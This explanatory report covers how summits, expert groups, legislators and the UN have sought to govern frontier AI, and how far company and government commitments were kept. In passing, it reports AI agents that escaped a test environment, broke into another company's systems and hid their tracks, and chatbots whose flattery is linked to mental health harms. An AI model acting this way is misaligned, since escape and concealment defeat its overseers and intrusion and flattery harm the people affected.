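# Multi-stakeholder and cross-party meetings on governing frontier AI, and the policies they produced

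## What these meetings are and how to tell whether they changed policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments, the companies that build these models, researchers, campaign groups and politicians of opposing parties have met repeatedly to work out how to govern them. A convening is an organised meeting, or series of meetings, meant to produce shared understanding, recommendations or rules. Some of these convenings bring together heads of government, while others gather a few dozen specialists without the press. They have produced declarations, company promises, codes and draft laws, but it is harder to tell whether they changed what governments and companies do.

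In a multi-stakeholder process, governments, companies, researchers and civil society (charities, unions, campaign groups) take part. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) uses a definition from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names: "many stakeholders working together in a learning process and towards a common goal". Some people use the term only for bodies whose members have an equal say in decisions, while others also apply it to a government that consults widely and then decides alone. The looser sense is more useful for frontier AI, because in most processes one participant makes the final decision. Cross-party engagement, which Americans call bipartisan, is narrower and involves politicians from two or more opposing parties.

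### Why governing frontier AI is disputed

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, generating images or operating a computer. Which of them count as "frontier" changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 as examples, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Lawmakers need a firmer line, so they often set it by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, for instance, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

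The central difficulty for policymakers is timing, because AI capabilities improve fast while evidence about risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK's House of Commons Library, that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The public is also divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

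### Who takes part, and what they want

Governments usually want both protection against severe harm and a share of the industry's growth, and these aims can conflict. Researchers tend to ask for access and information. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, along with a system for reporting harmful incidents.

AI companies want different policies, as their election spending shows. A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if it does not coordinate with their campaigns. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded one network of these committees, Leading the Future, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. A rival network, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, says it favours tighter regulation. Together they spent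 $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against a single candidate in New York. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the OpenAI-linked money is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The view that "industry" presents at a meeting therefore depends largely on which companies the organiser invites.

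Civil society is no more uniform. Some groups concentrate on catastrophic risks from future models, others on surveillance, discrimination, jobs or the climate. These priorities compete for space in any short text, so groups that attend a meeting may not see their own priorities in the result. In 2023 a bipartisan group of US senators held nine forums with witnesses from inside and outside the industry. More than a dozen civil society groups answered the resulting roadmap with a "shadow report" that put the public interest ahead of industry's. Partnership on AI, in *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation*, complains that the senators heard a range of witnesses but still put innovation, the industry's priority, first. The organisation runs multi-stakeholder processes itself, so it has an interest in the criticism, but the criticism points to a real difference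 between speaking at a meeting and deciding its outcome.

### Four designs

That difference depends largely on how the organisers set a convening up. Most fall into one of four designs.

| Design | Who sets the agenda | Who decides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of governments with invited guests | The host government, after talks with other states | The governments, usually by consensus |
| Expert group that a government commissions | The government, through its request | The group's chair or leaders |
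| Group of legislators from several parties | The legislators who lead it | Those legislators, then the whole chamber if they introduce a bill |
| Private closed-door workshop | The organiser, sometimes with a funder | The participants, if they write anything |

Governments sign any agreement reached at a summit, though other guests can lobby them. The host also decides whom to invite. The head of Partnership on AI was one of only a few civil society participants at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.

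Expert groups have more freedom over their conclusions than over their subject. In September 2024, California's governor asked three academic and policy leaders for a report. They decided what it said but left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, in line with how they understood his request. They also declined to back or oppose any particular bill. In the international report that Bengio chairs, the writers also kept full discretion over the content, while advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback.

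Legislators are the only people in the table who can turn their own text into binding law, although they need their colleagues' votes. Private workshops are the furthest removed from lawmaking. Their advantage is that participants can speak candidly, because they commonly agree not to reveal who said what. That agreement also makes the workshops' influence very hard to trace.

### From discussion to effect

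A meeting can succeed at several levels. Participants may issue a statement of what they agree the problem is, or go further and recommend what somebody should do. A company or state may then make a voluntary commitment or sign a code. A legislature may pass a statute. The last level is compliance by the companies the statute covers. The order is not fixed, and a legislature can act without any earlier declaration.

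Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next, because different people decide and they have to give up more. A minister can sign a declaration without asking parliament for anything. A company can easily promise to test its models, but the promise is harder to keep when a test result means delaying a product. In the US Congress, one member can introduce a bill, but passing it takes majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, but that count doesn't show how many became law. In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Rough found in October 2026 that the government had not introduced legislation for them. Parliament had given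 ministers some powers to make AI safety regulations under a different act, but ministers had not used them.

The best measurement of how far promises were kept covers the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

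These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guarded its weights but published nothing about it would score zero. Most of the commitments did not require publication, so the scores may understate compliance. Even so, an outsider could not confirm about half of what the companies promised to do. The pattern extends beyond the White House commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so.

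### Three ways a convening might change policy

The most obvious way a meeting can change policy is by teaching a legislator or official something that leads them to decide differently. If this happens, there should be a visible change of position, such as a minister dropping an objection or a committee amending a bill on the point that the experts raised. The most persuasive evidence would come from comparing people who received the information with similar people who did not, as experiments on legislators do.

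Citations are a poorer guide. A study by Love of 854 US federal rules, discussed in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. The side with the most technical material also does not necessarily submit it. *Honest Brokers* examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and finds that businesses offered less evidence than other commenters after controlling for comment length. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies control regulators by flooding them with studies through public comments, but the data do not cover private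 meetings.

A meeting may instead build a coalition that can win votes, without teaching anyone anything new. Legislators often know roughly what they think about a bill and want to know who else will support it. Evidence of such a coalition would be new co-sponsors from the other party, joint letters from groups that normally disagree, or former opponents who stop objecting before a vote. In June 2026, for example, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward a joint draft AI bill in the House of Representatives, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The joint draft is evidence of a coalition between the two of them. To credit a particular meeting with building a coalition, one would need to know that they were not already working together and that other members joined because of the meeting.

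The remaining route is drafting, where legislators and staff with little time can conveniently copy a ready-made definition or reporting procedure. Copying leaves the clearest trace, because researchers can compare documents line by line and check which came first. Sometimes legislators name their source, as the California Legislature did when it wrote in *SB 53* that the governor's expert group had "recommended sound principles". But legislators can cite experts to lend weight to what they already intended to do. Similar texts may also share an earlier source. When the California experts published in June 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo audits. Legislators who later adopted those features could have taken them from any of the three states or from companies' existing practice.

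### Why cause is hard to establish

A meeting changed policy if the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the meeting, and researchers have done little to estimate it. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019), a review of two decades of work on multi-stakeholder governance in many fields, lists the consequences of such governance among the subjects that need more study.

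One obstacle is that willing people choose to attend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature has 100 members and that organisers invite all of them to a workshop on a bill to require safety testing. Forty attend. Of these, 28 (70%) already support the bill. Of the 60 who stay away, 15 (25%) support it. The workshop changes two minds, so 30 of the 40 attendees (75%) vote for the bill, against 15 of the 60 absentees (25%). The organisers could truthfully report that attendees were three times as likely to support it. The gap of 50 percentage points divides like this:

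observed gap (50) = effect of the workshop on attendees (75 − 70 = 5) + difference that existed beforehand (70 − 25 = 45)

Nine-tenths of the apparent effect comes from who walked through the door. The bill gets 45 votes instead of 43 and fails either way.

Election spending offers a parallel. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs won all their safe races, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Voluntary commitments raise the same problem. Companies that signed earlier tended to get higher scores from Wang and colleagues, as one would expect if the companies already inclined to take precautions, or best able to afford them, signed first. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to report what they changed because of a commitment, separately from what they would have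 done anyway.

Participants can also reach agreement by weakening the text. Before California's legislature passed SB 53, the bill's drafters removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes "to address opposition concerns". Comparing successive drafts shows what was given up to gain support, which a count of signatures or votes would miss. Whether the concessions were worthwhile depends on whether a stronger law could have passed, since a modest law is still better than none.

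In other cases, one side wins agreement by conceding on a different subject. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), US senators negotiated a draft in 2026 that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Because of this preemption, the bargain's effect on safety is what the federal duties would achieve minus what the state laws would have achieved.

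Outside events also make a meeting's influence hard to judge, because they can prompt both the meeting and the law. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. The UK government responded by announcing a team to deal with such incidents. A workshop on AI agents held around the same time might wrongly get credit for that response.

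In the invented legislature, suppose an incident of this kind occurs just after the workshop and wins over four more attendees and six absentees. The bill now passes with 55 votes, from 34 attendees and 21 absentees. Support has risen by 15 points among attendees since before the workshop and by 10 among absentees, so the difference of 5 points, or two votes, is attributed to the workshop. Without the workshop, the bill would still have passed with 53 votes. This subtraction is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that the incident would have moved both groups equally. Attendees may follow AI news more closely, in which case the subtraction overstates the workshop's effect. It understates the effect if attendees went back and persuaded absent colleagues.

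Finally, some of the same people take part in several of these meetings, so the meetings are not independent of each other. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California report and was in the writing group for the 2026 international report. Singer also convenes "Track 2" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between people who do not negotiate for their governments, according to the biography on the Carnegie Endowment's page for the international report (Singer and Munga, 2026). Rishi Bommasani worked on both reports too, and helped score the companies on their White House commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, reviewed the California draft. If a proposal for incident reporting passed through all of these settings before a legislature adopted it, no one could tell from the wording of the law which setting had led the legislature to adopt it.

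## The international AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The best known of these meetings are four international AI summits: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. No treaty created the series, and no organisation runs it. Each host government chooses the guests and the agenda, so the subject has changed from one summit to the next.

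Governments issued a declaration of principles at each summit, but these declarations are hard to check against what the governments did later. Outsiders have had more success checking whether AI companies kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made in Seoul.

### How safety lost its place on the agenda

Britain focused the first summit on the most capable models and invited the United States, China, the leading AI companies and a small number of researchers and civil society groups. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. The signatories accepted that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to study the risks together, but they set no rules for developers. The declaration mattered mainly because the United States and China both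 endorsed its warning.

South Korea and Britain jointly organised the second summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Only ten countries and the EU took part in the leaders' declaration, whose text appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU set a more ambitious goal of developing shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Examples of such capabilities included helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers'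 statement.

The Paris summit produced no common thresholds. France had planned a much broader event, in which safety became one subject among many. The organisers ran separate tracks on innovation and culture, the future of work and other subjects, and opened working groups to outsiders in the months beforehand. A preview by Bello (2025), who followed the summits for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, listed 35 projects applying AI to fields such as healthcare and climate adaptation, along with a planned agreement on AI's environmental impact.

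Paris was also the first summit at which major powers openly refused to sign. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The two governments raised different objections. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

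The next summit, in New Delhi, was far larger. It was the first in the series held in the Global South and brought together heads of state, technology executives and policymakers for five days, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) puts attendance in the hundreds of thousands and describes a decisive shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations initially endorsed the declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), and a later count reached 91 endorsers. This time the United States and Britain signed, as did China and the EU, Bhavsar (2026) reports in *AI Impact Summit 2026*.

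The New Delhi declaration was easy to sign. Its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes, and one of their seven headings covers secure and trusted systems. The others include economic growth, science, wider access to AI resources and training for workers. The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while frontier safety shrank to a fraction of the text, so counting signatures is a poor way to measure progress on safety. The smaller share for safety does not necessarily mean that governments stopped caring about severe risks, because most of the new endorsers have no frontier developers to regulate, and access to the technology is a more pressing problem for them.

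### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Nine were North American firms that had made promises to the White House in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The British government had added more names to the official list by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, and the total later reached 20.

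In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company committed to publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. A safety framework describes which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy archive AGORA holds a copy of the eight-clause text.

| Clause | What the company undertook to do | What it could still decide for itself |
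|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before release | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated; explain how it chose them; monitor how close its models come | Where to put the thresholds, and how far to involve its home government |
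| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out clauses I to IV | How much to invest |
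| VI | Assign internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | How much is sufficient |
| VII | Publish how it is implementing clauses I to VI, and share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to it | Whether to involve outsiders at all |

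The core clauses, II to IV, together create what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments". For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do so, the company has to apply the safeguards in its framework and assess the remaining risk. If that risk is still above the threshold, it has to hold the model back. The companies have since implemented these commitments differently. Amazon's framework sets critical capability thresholds for weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Microsoft grades models by risk level, allowing deployment at low or medium risk and requiring further review and safeguards at high or critical risk.

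Each company sets its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether it has passed. The signatories agreed no penalty for breaking the promise and appointed nobody to monitor compliance. They could also change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

Part of the Seoul text restated the eight White House commitments of 2023, in the same order. Before the numbered clauses, the companies affirmed these as existing good practices: red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously), sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated content, reporting capabilities and limits, researching risks to society, and using AI to address major world problems. The new elements were the thresholds, the published framework with a deadline, and the participation of companies from outside North America.

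### How many companies kept the promise

The Midas Project, a US nonprofit that monitors technology companies, checked the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short, according to the summary of its tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among those that had missed some part of the commitments.

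Not all the documents that companies published were good. The Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and failed six companies. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them in 2025. The timing is consistent with the idea that the Seoul deadline pushed companies to publish, even if some were late. The deadline cannot explain the earliest frameworks, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2023. Eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in late 2025, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Zhipu had signed in May 2024, so signing late does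 not explain why it had none.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is accountable. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

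These low scores are measured against a severe standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The choice of benchmark also involves judgement, and one of the assessors had helped to write it. Their comparison between the companies is more telling. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where the combined best practice scored 75% and the median company 20%. Much of the shortfall therefore lies in practices that at least one competitor has already committed to.

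Several of the weaknesses concern commitments made in Seoul. Clause II called for thresholds, yet all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Clause IV included a promise to hold back a model in extreme cases, but most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Some also measured risk against what competitors were doing, which could lower standards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification, which is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul to explain changes publicly.

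A company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The research on the White House commitments comes somewhat closer to measuring conduct. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of what companies had done, using indicators worded directly from the commitments. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. It was unclear exactly what "protecting children" required, for example, so the team gave credit for any reasonable step.

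The average of 53% hides a sharp division. OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (both 67%) took the top six places. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| White House commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
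| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 92% is inflated because many of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public safety information with the government.

Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments but 34% from SaferAI, and Cohere's score dropped similarly, from 43% to 8%. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of meeting a fairly low standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared its written plans with those of a mature high-risk industry. The gap therefore does not mean that Anthropic took one set of promises more seriously than the other. Both teams agree that loose wording leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

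The Seoul commitments improved on the White House commitments in one respect. Companies had to produce a specific document by a set date, so a small nonprofit could report within days which ones had not. The White House had asked for nothing comparable, and more than two years after those commitments, researchers were still trying to work out what the companies had done.

### The scientific report and the safety institutes

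One of two lasting institutions linked to the summits is Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, where governments resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full report appeared in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. A hundred independent experts produced it, with backing from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The second full report came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, with shorter updates in between.

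The summits gave the report a mandate, a deadline and an audience of ministers. Scientists could have written a similar review without them, but governments would have had less reason to nominate advisers or read it. The report has continued to focus on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the summit hosts have moved on to investment and access. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel, with Bengio as co-chair.

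The other institution is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of Bletchley. Britain already had a taskforce doing this work, so the summit's main effect there was to speed it up and publicise it. Other governments followed. By early 2025, nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the EU's AI Office had formed a network for joint research and testing, but China is not a member.

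An institute can do little without access to models, which the summits were less successful at securing. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In the United States, access came through separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

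Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A summit may help start such an institute, but the institute's powers depend on the government that funds it. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would connect to the center's testing.

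### The case for the series, and the case against

The fullest defence of the summits comes from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written just before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued that the summits were the only international forum that concentrated on the most capable systems. They also argued that the regular timetable helped turn discussion into commitments, because governments could ask companies for frameworks in Seoul when everyone knew another summit would follow in Paris. And they thought that attention from heads of government had given safety teams inside AI companies more influence.

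That last claim is plausible, but the memo includes no measurement of it. Its writers, who included Bengio and two Google DeepMind employees, were also close to their subject, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop that informed the memo.

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum made a related case at a July 2025 panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). Meserole argued that some AI risks could emerge too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to act once the harm was visible. Companies therefore need a way to spot dangerous capabilities in advance, and most of the Seoul signatories had put a lot of work into building one. Meserole described the frameworks as still experimental. The Forum's members are the companies that write them, so it can be expected to judge them generously, but the argument shows why even a weak framework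 might be worth having as a first draft.

The strongest evidence that the summits mattered is that the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 also require developers to produce safety frameworks. California can fine a company that violates its own framework. The idea did not originate at the summits, and legislators could have taken it directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. But at Seoul, 16 companies from several countries agreed to it, and after that it was harder to argue that a legal duty to publish a framework was impractical. The summits probably made these laws easier to pass, though nobody has tested this.

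Most critics accept that the summits produced something but object to how governments run them. Each host can change the subject, and no permanent secretariat tracks old promises. For example, ministers in Seoul planned to develop shared thresholds, but the next host had no duty to complete the work, and it remains unfinished. Velasco and colleagues wanted a small permanent team, meetings of ministers and technical experts between the annual summits, and coordination between past, present and future hosts. They also recognised that leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it to suit their own country, so a fixed agenda might lose the series the high-level attention that made it useful.

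Eighteen months later, in an update under the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series had grown but still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They thought these limited its long-term effect on policy.

Civil society groups complain that no independent body checks whether governments and companies keep their promises, and that people who deal with the harms of AI are largely absent from the discussions. Tewari and Hickok (2026) report in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* that participants raised both objections at a meeting during the week of the New Delhi summit, co-hosted by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups. Many participants, particularly those from the Global South, understood safety first as protection from harms that are already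 happening, such as discrimination and misinformation.

At a workshop in May 2026, more than 65 participants from five regions turned such complaints into requests for the next host. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), they asked for travel funding, help with visas, a say in the agenda as well as a place at the meetings, and a public register that lists a named owner and a timetable for each commitment. The register would cost the least of these, and it would address the problem that both compliance studies ran into.

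The requests for wider participation are harder to reconcile with what the Oxford group wants. Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the summit in two. Fifteen countries and the EU, with the leading AI companies as members or observers, would negotiate on advanced AI, and a larger group would discuss AI in the public interest. This would keep other topics from crowding out frontier safety, as they did in Paris and New Delhi. But it would also exclude most countries and most civil society groups from the talks on the most dangerous systems, while giving the companies a place in them. A small group may well reach agreement faster, but the plan does not settle whether others would regard that agreement as legitimate.

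Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda.

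Stakeholders consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) were frustrated with summits that end in principles and wanted Geneva to go further. Swiss officials told the May workshop that they were considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN's dialogue on AI. For now, the series' limited continuity comes from hosts working together. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*.

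## The United Nations dialogue on AI governance

The United Nations has a separate process from the AI summits, with a written mandate and a seat for each of its 193 member states, whereas summit hosts choose their own guests and subjects. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, set up an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of scientists to inform it. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can make rules. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its main text was a summary that its two co-chairs wrote in their own names.

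### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The idea for the dialogue came from an expert advisory body on AI, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, convened in 2023. In its 2024 report, the group called for an independent scientific body and a forum for policy discussion. Governments took up both proposals that September in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The experts' influence is unusually easy to trace here because governments adopted their proposals within months. But neither a forum nor a scientific body restricts anyone, so the proposals required little of governments.

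The Compact left the details open. UN officials consulted governments on two days in early 2025 and other stakeholders on one day, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the scientific panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general issues an open call and recommends 40 people, considering expertise, region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts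 of interest. The first panel had more than 2,600 candidates. Governments may nominate candidates and, through the General Assembly, approve the final list, so the panel's independence depends partly on their restraint.

Each year the panel writes one report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In it, the panel can describe what a policy does but cannot tell governments to adopt it.

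The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and takes place alongside existing UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and draft a summary. Both the Dialogue and the panel are limited to non-military AI. Neither receives new money from the UN's regular budget, so travel support for participants from poorer countries depends on donations.

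### The panel's first report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the report the summits commissioned, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. The panel documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

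The panel also found that dozens of instruments for governing AI exist, but that they rely heavily on cooperation from the companies they are supposed to control, and few include any measure of whether they work. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) highlights this finding. The panel plans a separate brief on the effectiveness of such instruments before its next annual report.

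Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves the Dialogue to decide what should follow from the findings. Tanner and colleagues report that AI policy specialists at a closed discussion later that month saw growing agreement about AI's risks, partly because the UN report and the summits' report cover many of the same issues. Bengio led both reports, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it would be if two unconnected groups had written them.

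### Eight months of preparation and two days in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, became co-chairs of the first Dialogue at the end of October 2025. From January they held regional, thematic and online consultations, and the UN received 1,532 written submissions by the 30 April deadline. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

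The resolution lists seven themes, which the co-chairs combined into four:

| Discussion in Geneva | Themes from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety; compatibility between different approaches to governance |
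| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

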